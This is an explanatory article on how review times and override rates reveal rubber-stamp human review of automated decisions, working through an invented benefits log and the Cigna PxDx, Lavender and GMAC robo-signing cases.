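# Review Times and Override Rates as Evidence of Rubber-Stamp Review

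## What do review times and override rates measure?

Review times and override rates are statistics about people who check the output of automated decision systems. For example, software might recommend that an insurance company refuse a medical claim or that a welfare agency stop a benefit, and an employee has to approve the recommendation before it takes effect. The review time is how long the employee spent on the case. The override rate is how often employees depart from the software's recommendations. Journalists, auditors, regulators and lawyers use the two figures to judge whether anyone really looked at the cases. Approving an output without examining whether it is right is usually called rubber-stamp review, or nominal review.

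The raw material is normally a review log, the record of who reviewed which case, when, what they opened and what they decided.

### One claim in the log

In an invented example, a part-time cleaner applies for housing benefit. The agency's software adds up the month's deposits in her bank account and recommends refusal because the total, £1,640, is over the income limit of £1,500. But £400 of that was a tenancy deposit returned by her old landlord, so her income was £1,240 and the recommendation is wrong. The next morning a caseworker picks up the claim, and the log records the following.

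| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:15:00 | System recommends refusal; case enters the queue |
| 08:58:00 | Queue software assigns the case to the caseworker |
| 09:04:00 | Caseworker opens the file |
| 09:04:20 | Views the summary page |
| 09:05:00 | Views the tenancy agreement |
| 09:05:35 | Views the bank statement |
| 09:09:35 | Views the payslip |
| 09:10:50 | Opens the decision screen |
| 09:11:30 | Enters the decision, "pay £280 a month"; log marks the output as changed |

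Any event log needs a case identifier, an activity name and a timestamp, according to the *Survey and cross-benchmark comparison of remaining time prediction methods* (2018). Fuller logs, like those in *Why am I Waiting?* (2022), also record when a task became available, when work on it began and ended, and who did it. *Business Process Simulation* (2024) defines several durations that analysts of office processes derive from these records. Waiting time runs from when a task becomes available until someone starts it, processing time from start to finish, and cycle time over the whole span. The cleaner's claim waited 6 hours 49 minutes and took 7 minutes 30 seconds to process. The 7 minutes 30 seconds is the handling time, which is the time between a reviewer opening a case and deciding it. Someone who knows only when the claim came in and when the decision went out can calculate only the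 cycle time, nearly seven hours, which shows very little about the review.

Some logs cannot be used to calculate review times or override rates. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. A log with only those fields would not record when the operator began the review or what the operator decided.

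Even the good log above has a four-minute gap, from 09:05:35 to 09:09:35. The caseworker may have been reading the bank statement line by line, or may have been away from the desk. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) describes the same difficulty with doctors' use of patient records, where a three-minute gap can mean reading or absence. Analysts usually pick a cut-off and treat longer gaps as absence. Across the 102 studies in the review, cut-offs ranged from five seconds to five minutes. The caseworker's measured time on the cleaner's claim is 135 seconds with a 45-second cut-off, 210 seconds with a 90-second cut-off, and the full 450 seconds with a five-minute cut-off.

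Seventeen of the studies reported that such measures may be too low, for instance because people read without clicking, and six that they may be too high. Only eight reported any validation of their measures. Recorded start times can also be too late. *Repairing Activity Start Times to Improve Business Process Simulation* (2022) addresses logs in which people began work before the recorded start, so part of their work is counted as waiting. A caseworker who reads a paper file first, and opens the electronic one only to enter the decision, will seem to have spent much less time on the case than they did.

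### Two statistics from ten cases

Here is the same caseworker's log for the first ten cases of the morning, also invented. The cleaner's claim is case 3.

| Case | Opened | Entry made | Seconds | Documents viewed | System output | Caseworker's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:10 | 09:02:52 | 42 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 | 09:03:05 | 09:03:40 | 35 | 0 | Pay £310 | Pay £310 |
| 3 | 09:04:00 | 09:11:30 | 450 | 3 | Refuse | Pay £280 |
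| 4 | 09:12:00 | 09:12:38 | 38 | 1 | Pay £190 | Pay £190 |
| 5 | 09:13:00 | 09:16:20 | 200 | 2 | Pay £295 | Pay £295, letter to claimant reworded |
| 6 | 09:17:00 | 09:17:30 | 30 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 7 | 09:18:00 | 09:21:00 | 180 | 2 | Refuse | Asks claimant for a missing payslip |
| 8 | 09:21:30 | 09:22:15 | 45 | 1 | Pay £240 | Pay £240 |
| 9 | 09:23:00 | 09:25:00 | 120 | 2 | Refuse | Passes case to a senior colleague |
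| 10 | 09:25:30 | 09:26:30 | 60 | 1 | Pay £330 | Pay £330 |

The ten cases took 1,200 seconds in total, so the mean is 1,200 ÷ 10 = 120 seconds. The median, the midpoint of the ten times in order, is 52.5 seconds. Cases 7 and 9 ended without a decision, and leaving them out lowers the mean to 900 ÷ 8 = 112.5 seconds. Neither the means nor the median describes the approvals very well, because the six cases in which the caseworker simply accepted the output took 250 seconds in total, about 42 seconds each, and the other four took 950.

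Outsiders rarely get a log like this, so they have to estimate review times. Suppose a journalist knows only that the caseworker gets through 150 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours. Dividing 27,000 seconds by 150 gives an average of 180 seconds per case. This counts all the time at work as review, so it is an upper limit on the true average, as long as the hours are right and the caseworker doesn't take files home. If meetings and telephone calls take up two hours of the day, the estimate falls to 132 seconds. The average also doesn't show how much review times vary, since a day of identical two-minute reviews can have the same average as a day with a few long reviews and many very short ones.

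*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guidance post from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a person who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That person would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute, assuming an eight-hour day with no other duties. The AEPD adds that other duties would make the job still less feasible. An estimate like this can show that a full reading was impossible, but not how much of each report the person needed to read, which depends on the task.

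An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output, and the override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases reviewed. Only case 3 of the ten cases is an override, so the override rate is 10%. The agreement rate, which is one minus the override rate, is 90%, even though the caseworker plainly accepted the output in only six cases.

The other three cases are harder to classify. In case 5, the caseworker edited the letter but didn't change the decision. Case 9 is a deferral, since somebody else will decide it. In case 7, the caseworker asked for more information. If the payslip arrives on Thursday and the claimant then gets her money, the override will appear in Thursday's log. An agency that counts only decided cases would report an override rate of 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. An agency that counts everything except plain acceptance as an override would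 report 40%.

Software makers also define "override" differently. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and software agents, counts any approval of a modified output as an override and adds an optional flag for whether the person kept the underlying decision or substituted a different one. By that definition, case 5 is also an override and the rate is 20%. The flag is useful because many reworded letters suggest that the system writes badly, while many reversed decisions suggest that it decides badly. Comparing two organisations' override rates requires knowing which events each of them counted.

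Neither figure measures whether the system was right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that evaluators separate machine errors that reviewers correct, machine errors they accept, correct outputs they change for no good reason, and unclear cases they pass to someone else to settle. Case 3 was a corrected error. If the £400 had been wages, the caseworker's change would have been a mistake, but every entry in the log could have been the same. The reason for an override therefore matters nearly as much as the count, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations in *Human review* to log both.

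### Why a signature is not enough

People look at review times and override rates because the law often requires a human to take part in a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada's rules for federal agencies require a human to make the final decision where the likely impact is high, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that use facial recognition. These examples come from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), which surveys 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents. The legal opposite of rubber-stamp review is meaningful human involvement, in which a person with authority, competence and information considers the case before the decision takes effect. Regulators and courts differ on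 the tests for it.

A signature is poor evidence of any of that. If the caseworker had opened the cleaner's file and pressed "refuse" four seconds later, the decision would carry the same name and date stamp as one that took an hour. Organisations can also be sincerely wrong about their own practice. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers in the regulator's work on recruitment software believed their tools only supported decisions that people made, while the evidence pointed to decisions by the tools alone. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can be provably free of tampering and still fail to establish the legally decisive fact.

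Ben Green concludes that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms give false security. Twenty of the 41 documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, and he argues that an agency can get round such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen others stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He thinks these fail too, because most of the research he reviews finds people bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. An agency then adopts a faulty system because it expects an employee to catch the errors. When the employee misses them, the employee is blamed instead of the managers and vendors who chose the system.

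His argument counts against using the override rate to measure the quality of review, since reviewers can override a tool often and badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions often depart from the recommendations of risk-assessment tools, and Green cites evidence that they frequently do so to detain defendants whom the tool would release, which raises detention rates. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate does not by itself show good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. But Green also reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and he leaves open how far better design could improve human oversight.

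### Deferring to the machine

The usual psychological explanation for rubber-stamp review is automation bias, in which reviewers defer to a system's output when their own check would have shown it to be wrong. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) defines it similarly and considers it most dangerous when the reviewer is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

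To measure it, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then had them repeat the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in view. In about 7% of cases, an expert gave up an initially correct judgment and followed wrong advice from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Overall, the experts still did better with the AI than without it. This was a small online experiment on one task, so the 7% figure can't be used to estimate how often the same thing happens in a benefits office.

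The two-stage design is the part that carries over, because an ordinary review log has no first stage. Researchers who study advice-taking use a ratio, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. A caseworker who would have awarded £200, sees a recommendation of £300 and settles on £280 has a weight of 80 ÷ 100, or 0.8. If the caseworker would have awarded £300 anyway, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that in yes-or-no decisions, too, nobody can infer reliance when the person's first judgment already matches the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, similarly concludes that agreement alone does not show how the advice influenced the person. The ten-row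 log has no column for I, so the caseworker in Case 1, who viewed no documents and took 42 seconds, could have deferred to the machine or seen at once that the claim had to fail.

Public arguments about automated decisions often infer from short review times and rare disagreement that the reviewers did not review the cases. This is the natural reading of a figure like the 1.2 seconds per claim that journalists reported for the American health insurer Cigna, and it may well be correct in a given case. The two main alternative explanations are that the system is accurate, which leaves a careful reviewer little to change, or that the cases are easy, so a proper check takes only moments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, allows in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool while raising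 doubts about independent judgment.

An accurate system can also have inattentive reviewers, who may stop checking its output because it is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites Lyell and Coiera, who reported in 2016 that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

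## What does Cigna's figure of 1.2 seconds per claim show?

Cigna uses a process called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to decide whether to pay for certain cheap tests and treatments. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published the investigation jointly with The Capitol Forum. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, and a lawsuit that repeats it has not yet come to trial.

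### How a bill becomes a refusal

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in around 2010 to find savings, developed the process with his team. At the time, a nurse screened a claim and a doctor reviewed it before Cigna refused it on medical grounds. Former executives told the reporters that this could cost a few hundred dollars. For a low-cost test, it was cheaper to pay the claim. Muney's team therefore drew up a list of procedures and the diagnoses that would justify each one, and had software check claims against it.

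Cigna's fact sheet on PxDx and the former employees in the article together give the following steps:

1. A patient has a test, and the patient's doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on the list for that procedure. For a vitamin D test, more than 200 diagnosis codes are.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
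4. If they don't match, the software flags the claim and sends it to a medical director, one of the doctors whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs the refusal electronically, in a batch with others.
6. Cigna sends a letter explaining the refusal. The patient can appeal, or the doctor can send the bill again with a different diagnosis code.

The two accounts differ mainly over step 5. Cigna says the medical director reviews the claim at that point, while the former employees say the director only signs.

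Cigna adds that it uses PxDx for about 50 procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process. No doctor sees those claims, so the 94% is not an agreement rate. The override rate is the share of the other 6% that the medical directors decided to pay after all, and the fact sheet doesn't give that number. It can't be calculated from the 300,000 refusals either, because the published numbers fit different rates. Assuming the 94% also held in 2022, the software handled 5 million claims in the two months if the directors refused every claim they received, or about 5.6 million if they paid one in ten.

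The article also describes a 2014 decision that helps explain why the reviews had to be quick. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nervous system test without looking at the patient's file. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would mean refusing more than 17,800 claims a year and would save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. If each refusal had cost a few hundred dollars to process, Cigna would have lost money. Cigna added the test to the list, so for claims like these a fast review replaced automatic payment, and a slow review was never a likely alternative.

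### The evidence behind the article

The reporters' main document was an internal spreadsheet. Cigna's medical directors receive a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they have handled, and the reporters saw a version that named the directors. Former Cigna doctors told them that the figures in the "PxDx" column were refusals. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

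According to the scorecard, Dr Cheryl Dopke refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, and Dr Richard Capek handled more than 80,000 refusals in the same period. Dr Paul Rossi refused more than 63,000 in two months early that year. None of the three responded to the reporters. Their totals come to at least 264,000. If the 300,000 refusals are from the same two months, these three doctors made well over four fifths of them, and the 1.2-second average mostly reflects how they worked.

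One former Cigna doctor told the reporters anonymously that the job was "click and submit" and that 50 claims took ten seconds. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Muney told the reporters that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". His statement carries particular weight because he designed the process and still defends it. He thought making doctors review every refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would force Cigna to hire many more of them. But he was a former executive by the time of the interview, so he is a better witness to the design than to what the directors did in 2022.

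### Testing the number

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, which is not much time for a group of doctors over two months. Dopke's 121,000 claims would have taken her about 40 hours, or roughly one working week out of eight.

The scorecard totals provide a separate check that doesn't use the 1.2-second figure. Two months contain about 40 eight-hour working days, which is 320 hours, or 1,152,000 seconds. Dividing this by a doctor's number of refusals gives the longest average time that doctor could have spent on a claim. The table compares these limits with the other speeds derived from the article.

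| Basis | Calculation | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the article | Not given | 1.2 |
| Dopke's total | 1,152,000 ÷ 121,000 | At most 9.5 |
| Capek's total | 1,152,000 ÷ 80,000 | At most 14.4 |
| Rossi's total | 1,152,000 ÷ 63,000 | At most 18.3 |
| Former doctor's description | 10 ÷ 50 | 0.2 |
| Counter on the web page | 5,515 ÷ 6,618 | 0.83 |

These numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. The limits of 9.5, 14.4 and 18.3 seconds assume the doctors did nothing except PxDx for two months. Longer hours would raise the limits, but not by much. With 60-hour weeks, Dopke's limit rises to about 14 seconds. The former doctor's 0.2 seconds is one person's recollection of the time it took to click through a batch.

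The article doesn't explain the calculation behind the 1.2-second figure. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's follow-up, *Congressional Committee, Regulators Question Cigna System That Lets Its Doctors Deny Claims* (2023), attributes it to "internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast they worked". So Cigna apparently kept some record of time, but it isn't clear what period the record covered. It could have been the time between a doctor opening a batch and signing it, or all the time the doctor was logged in to the PxDx screen.

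The figure also depends on how the average was calculated. Suppose one doctor refuses 100,000 claims at 0.6 seconds each and another refuses 10,000 at 6 seconds each. The average over all 110,000 claims is about 1.1 seconds, but the average of the two doctors' times per claim is 3.3 seconds. Without the spreadsheet, a reader can't tell which kind of average the 1.2 seconds is.

A more basic problem is that handling time starts when a reviewer opens a case, but a reviewer can sign a batch without opening any of the cases in it. The time per claim is then the time spent on the batch divided by the number of claims. A doctor who looks at a list for a minute and signs it has spent 1.2 seconds per claim if the list has 50 claims, and 0.12 seconds if it has 500, although the doctor did the same thing both times.

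The article's web page had a counter showing how many claims Cigna's doctors "could have denied" since the reader opened it. A copy on file with the North Dakota legislature shows 6,618 claims after 1 hour, 31 minutes and 55 seconds, or 5,515 seconds. Since 5,515 × 1.2 is exactly 6,618, the counter was running at 1.2 claims per second, not 1.2 seconds per claim. At the speed given in the text, it would have reached only about 4,596. Most likely, whoever programmed the counter multiplied by 1.2 when they should have divided. The text and the follow-up both give 1.2 seconds per claim, which suggests that the counter is wrong and the text is right, but only the original calculation could settle it. The error makes little practical difference, since 0.83 seconds is no more plausible as a careful review than 1.2, though it does show how carelessly people can handle a number that later appears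 in a lawsuit.

The limits from the scorecard are therefore better evidence than the 1.2-second average. They require only a count of cases and a generous assumption about working hours, so they would hold even if the average were several times too low. But they depend on the former doctors being right that the column counts refusals each director personally signed.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna first responded in March 2023 that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". When the reporters asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company called that description "incorrect" and repeatedly declined to elaborate. In May it gave four examples of what it considered mistakes or omissions. According to the follow-up, they concerned the difference between refusing care and refusing payment, whether doctors had an incentive to refuse, who kept the savings, and whether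 PxDx applied to all claims. None concerned the 1.2 seconds, but this is weak evidence that Cigna accepted the figure, because the four were only examples.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) later denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the figure. Three weeks after that, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed, Cigna called the figure "inaccurate" and said that evidence from the case would show this. It did not offer its own figure.

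The joint report also contains Cigna's fullest account of step 5. According to Cigna, a medical director reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the refusal if they agreed that the treatment was unnecessary. Cigna says the directors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already summarized the medical literature. It does not claim in the report that the directors read patients' medical records.

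In 1.2 seconds, a doctor probably couldn't read a single claim's two codes and compare them with a policy that lists 200 acceptable diagnoses, unless the doctor knew the policy by heart. A doctor might average 1.2 seconds per claim across a batch. If all 50 claims were for vitamin D tests and had the same unlisted diagnosis code, one comparison would cover them all. Neither the article nor the joint report says whether Cigna sorted its batches like this.

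But a doctor who compares the codes with the policy is only repeating the software's check. Software seldom makes mistakes in looking up a code on a list, so even a very conscientious doctor would nearly always agree with it. The software can't judge whether this particular patient needed the test, and more time with the same two codes wouldn't help the doctor judge that either.

The article's opening case is an example. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, in a letter that Dopke signed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then went to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and decided the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

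Whether the software made an error here depends on the standard. The refusal may well have been correct if the test was whether the diagnosis code was on the list, but the independent reviewer found that it was wrong on whether the patient needed the test. There is some disagreement about that finding. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, a commentary in an American trade publication, considers this a poor example, though its author has little doubt that Cigna refuses some claims it should pay.

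Cigna's other main argument is that PxDx never stops anyone from getting care. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) stressed that the process begins only after treatment, when the bill arrives. It said that most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim. This is a fair point about how much harm a wrong refusal does, and the original article reports it, but it has no bearing on whether a doctor reviewed the claim.

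Some critics seem to have imagined a different kind of review from the one Cigna describes. Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner of California, told the reporters it was hard to imagine that spending seconds on medical records complied with the state's rules, but nobody in the article claims that the directors read medical records in those seconds. The Maryland Insurance Administration was more careful, writing that medical directors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output without any further review. This statement leaves open whether the directors did any further review, and it doesn't depend on the exact number of seconds.

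The evidence so far makes it very likely that Cigna's medical directors did not consider most of these patients individually. The scorecard totals leave no time for individual review, Muney says the process didn't involve it, and Cigna itself describes a check of codes and policies. The figure of 1.2 seconds adds little to this evidence. It also can't show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, since a refusal that nobody examined may still be correct.

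### The lawsuit in California

Four months after the article, a group of patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. The case is *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. By the third revision of the complaint there were six plaintiffs, who wanted to represent everyone in the same position. They made three claims:

- Cigna owed them benefits that it had wrongly refused.
- Cigna had broken its duty, as the company that decided claims under their employers' health plans, to follow the terms of those plans.
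- Cigna had broken California's law on unfair competition, by letting software make decisions that state law reserves for doctors.

Cigna asked the judge, Dale Drozd, to dismiss all three. In a motion against an earlier version of the complaint, Cigna (2024) had called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and quoted Muney's view that PxDx simply found claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

Drozd gave his decision in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage of an American lawsuit, a judge normally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would break the law. Drozd therefore let the plaintiffs go on trying to prove that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim and refused claims without thinking about them, but he did not find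 that either allegation was true.

Drozd's best-known passage is about the wording of the health plans. According to the complaint, Cigna's policies said that a medical director would determine whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used PxDx to refuse the claims. Drozd held that Cigna was in effect reading the policy to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this conflicted with the policy's plain language. He held this even assuming that he had to defer to Cigna's interpretation as far as the law allows, so the second claim survived.

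This reasoning did not depend on the speed of review. If a plan promises that a doctor will make the decision, a doctor who signs whatever the software produced presumably breaks that promise, whether the signature comes after a second or an hour. An insurer whose policies promised less might have won on this point.

Drozd did cite the 1.2 seconds in his ruling on the third claim. A California statute allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the relevant field, to refuse a request for medical reasons. Cigna again pointed out that its medical directors were doctors. Drozd replied that, on the facts alleged, the software rather than the doctors refused the claims, and that the doctors "allegedly cannot even provide oversight" if they spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figure therefore supported his decision, but only as an allegation that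 he had to accept for the time being. He did not say how many seconds would have been enough.

Drozd considered evidence on one issue, which was whether the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow, had gone through PxDx. Cigna said they had not, and submitted a statement by Dr Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers. She said that patients always receive a separate letter when Cigna refuses a claim through PxDx, and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs objected that Cigna often failed to tell people about PxDx, but they had no evidence for this. Drozd concluded that the three could not sue over a process that hadn't decided their claims, and he dismissed them from the second and third claims in the lawsuit.

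Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, had complained about an unpaid ultrasound scan. According to Cigna's fact sheet, most ultrasounds don't go through PxDx. A claimant can't rely on the average for a review process without a record showing that their own claim went through it.

All six plaintiffs lost the first claim, for unpaid benefits. To win it, they had to point to terms in their health plans that entitled them to payment, regardless of whether anyone had reviewed their insurance claims properly. They relied mostly on general phrases about "covered health services" and on Cigna's coverage policy, which is a set of guidelines for deciding claims and not the plan itself.

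Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to revise the complaint again, but they chose not to. That left three of them, Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, with the claim about Cigna's duty to follow the plans. Dababneh and Abbas could also continue with the claim under California law, but Rentsch had brought his too late. He had been told in a 2016 letter that Cigna used PxDx on his insurance claim.

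In its answer, Cigna denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. That admission may matter more than whether PxDx is called an algorithm, because the promise in the policies is about who determines medical necessity.

### What the parties may still bring out

The plaintiffs will next ask the judge to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all other affected patients. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, they argue that a class action is suitable because Cigna treated everyone's claims the same way. Cigna answers that each procedure has its own coverage policy and that the reasons for refusal differ from claim to claim. An average review time helps the plaintiffs as a sign of a common practice, but it can't show how long a doctor spent on any one class member's claim.

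The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2025) originally gave the plaintiffs until 22 August 2026 to file their motion. The latest proposed deadline is 29 October 2026, with Cigna's reply due on 11 January 2027. Both sides submitted these dates for the judge's approval in late August in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which names only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs. Under the existing schedule, the trial would start on 30 November 2027.

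A second lawsuit about PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut. Patients filed it on 2 November 2023. According to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), Cigna asked the court the following March to dismiss it as the product of a misleading article. The two groups of plaintiffs share much of their evidence, and their lawyers have agreed to question Cigna's witnesses jointly so that each testifies only once before trial. They have arranged to question the company's second official representative on 13–15 October 2026.

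The only review time in Drozd's ruling or the joint report is the 1.2 seconds that the plaintiffs took from ProPublica, and the stipulation contains none. But Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. If these include the spreadsheets that the reporters saw, the plaintiffs' experts could find out how Cigna measured the time and whether 1.2 seconds is right. To find out what the doctors did in that time, they would also need to know how many claims were in a batch, what the screen displayed, and how often a medical director took a claim out of the batch and paid it.

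## How have others measured the speed of review?

Besides Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, well-known figures for the speed of review come from an officer's account to journalists, sworn testimony about mortgage paperwork, and timestamps in a court computer system. Only the officer's account involves software that recommends a decision. The other two are useful for comparison because the person signing also had to check something that somebody else had prepared.

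### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using a system named Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. They interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

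The 20-second figure comes from one of the six, a senior officer identified as B. He said he spent about that long on each target, reviewed dozens a day and had no value "apart from being a stamp of approval". He used the time to check that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so marking a woman was probably an error. The officers said this was the only human check on Lavender's choice when the target was a suspected junior militant.

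B.'s figure is therefore the time for one narrow task. It leaves out tracking the person to a house and the military's separate estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. But according to the officers, nothing in the process would have revealed that Lavender had marked the wrong man.

They also said the military knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it marked, because intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of them by hand. About two weeks into the war, after that check, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. This error rate may not hold for the whole period. B. said that on days without enough targets the military attacked people with lower scores, and a lower threshold would normally include more people who aren't militants.

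B.'s description of the check is much more damaging than the 20 seconds it took, because checking only the target's sex can't catch a man marked by mistake, however long the check lasts. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people and was wrong about 100 of them, 20 of whom were women. A perfect check of the target's sex would catch those 20 and miss the other 80. B. said that most of the mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man, and listening to the voice for 20 minutes wouldn't have caught those.

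The number of targets doesn't confirm the 20 seconds, either. If "dozens" means 50 a day, B.'s checks would have taken about 17 minutes in total at 20 seconds each. In an eight-hour shift with no other duties, he could have spent more than nine minutes on each. Unlike Cigna's totals, B.'s leave time for careful review, so the 20-second figure depends on his memory. He also said in the same article that the check took "just a few seconds".

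The Israeli military denies the officers' account. It told +972 that such systems are "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In a statement printed in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people the military could attack. These replies describe what the rules require of analysts, which doesn't show that analysts followed them, and neither reply gives a time per target.

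The 20-second figure has little independent support. A later article in +972 Magazine attributes it to "intelligence officers", but the original investigation quotes only one, B., for it. The Guardian published its own coverage, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper. The officers do agree on how limited the check was, which is more important. They differ on how long the practice lasted. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two of the war, but the others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists at about that time.

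B. is anonymous, so nobody outside +972 and Local Call can question him. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. If those systems keep a review log, the military could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long analysts had each file open and what they looked at.

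### Ten thousand signatures a month

In 2010, lawyers for American homeowners found that mortgage companies had employees who signed foreclosure papers in bulk. Journalists called them "robo-signers". The best known was Jeffrey Stephan, who led the document processing team at GMAC, a lender that later became Ally Financial. When a lender asks a court for permission to take a house, it normally files an affidavit (a sworn written statement) about the loan and the debt. Stephan's job was to check and sign such documents.

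That June, Stephan gave a deposition, or sworn pretrial testimony, in a Maine case. He said he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly as many as 10,000, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*.

A month of 22 eight-hour working days contains 633,600 seconds, so he could have spent at most 106 seconds on each of 6,000 documents, or 63 seconds on each of 10,000. He also had a team to run, so the real times were presumably shorter. He estimated the total himself, and the wide range shows that the estimate was rough.

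It is also a count of documents, not borrowers. ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* describes him as reviewing 10,000 foreclosure cases a month, but one foreclosure can require several documents. If each case had two documents, the limit of 63 seconds per document would become just over two minutes per case.

These limits are far longer than B.'s 20 seconds or Cigna's 1.2 seconds, and on their own they wouldn't have proved much. A minute may be enough to compare a name and a balance with a computer record. GMAC could also have argued that Stephan's team had checked the figures before he signed.

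Stephan's other answers ruled this out. He testified that neither he nor his team verified the information. He glanced at the borrower's name, the debt and a few other numbers, then signed. The law also required him to sign in front of a notary, an official who confirms the signer's identity, but the notary got the papers later.

These admissions mattered because they contradicted the affidavits. Cox, the lawyer who questioned Stephan in the Maine case, compared the two in a court filing, which emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?* quotes from a press report. Stephan had sworn that he had personal knowledge of the facts and custody of the loan documents, but neither claim was true. A sworn claim of personal knowledge is false if the signer has none, whether he signs ten documents a month or 10,000, so a court could reject the affidavits without deciding how many seconds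 a proper check takes.

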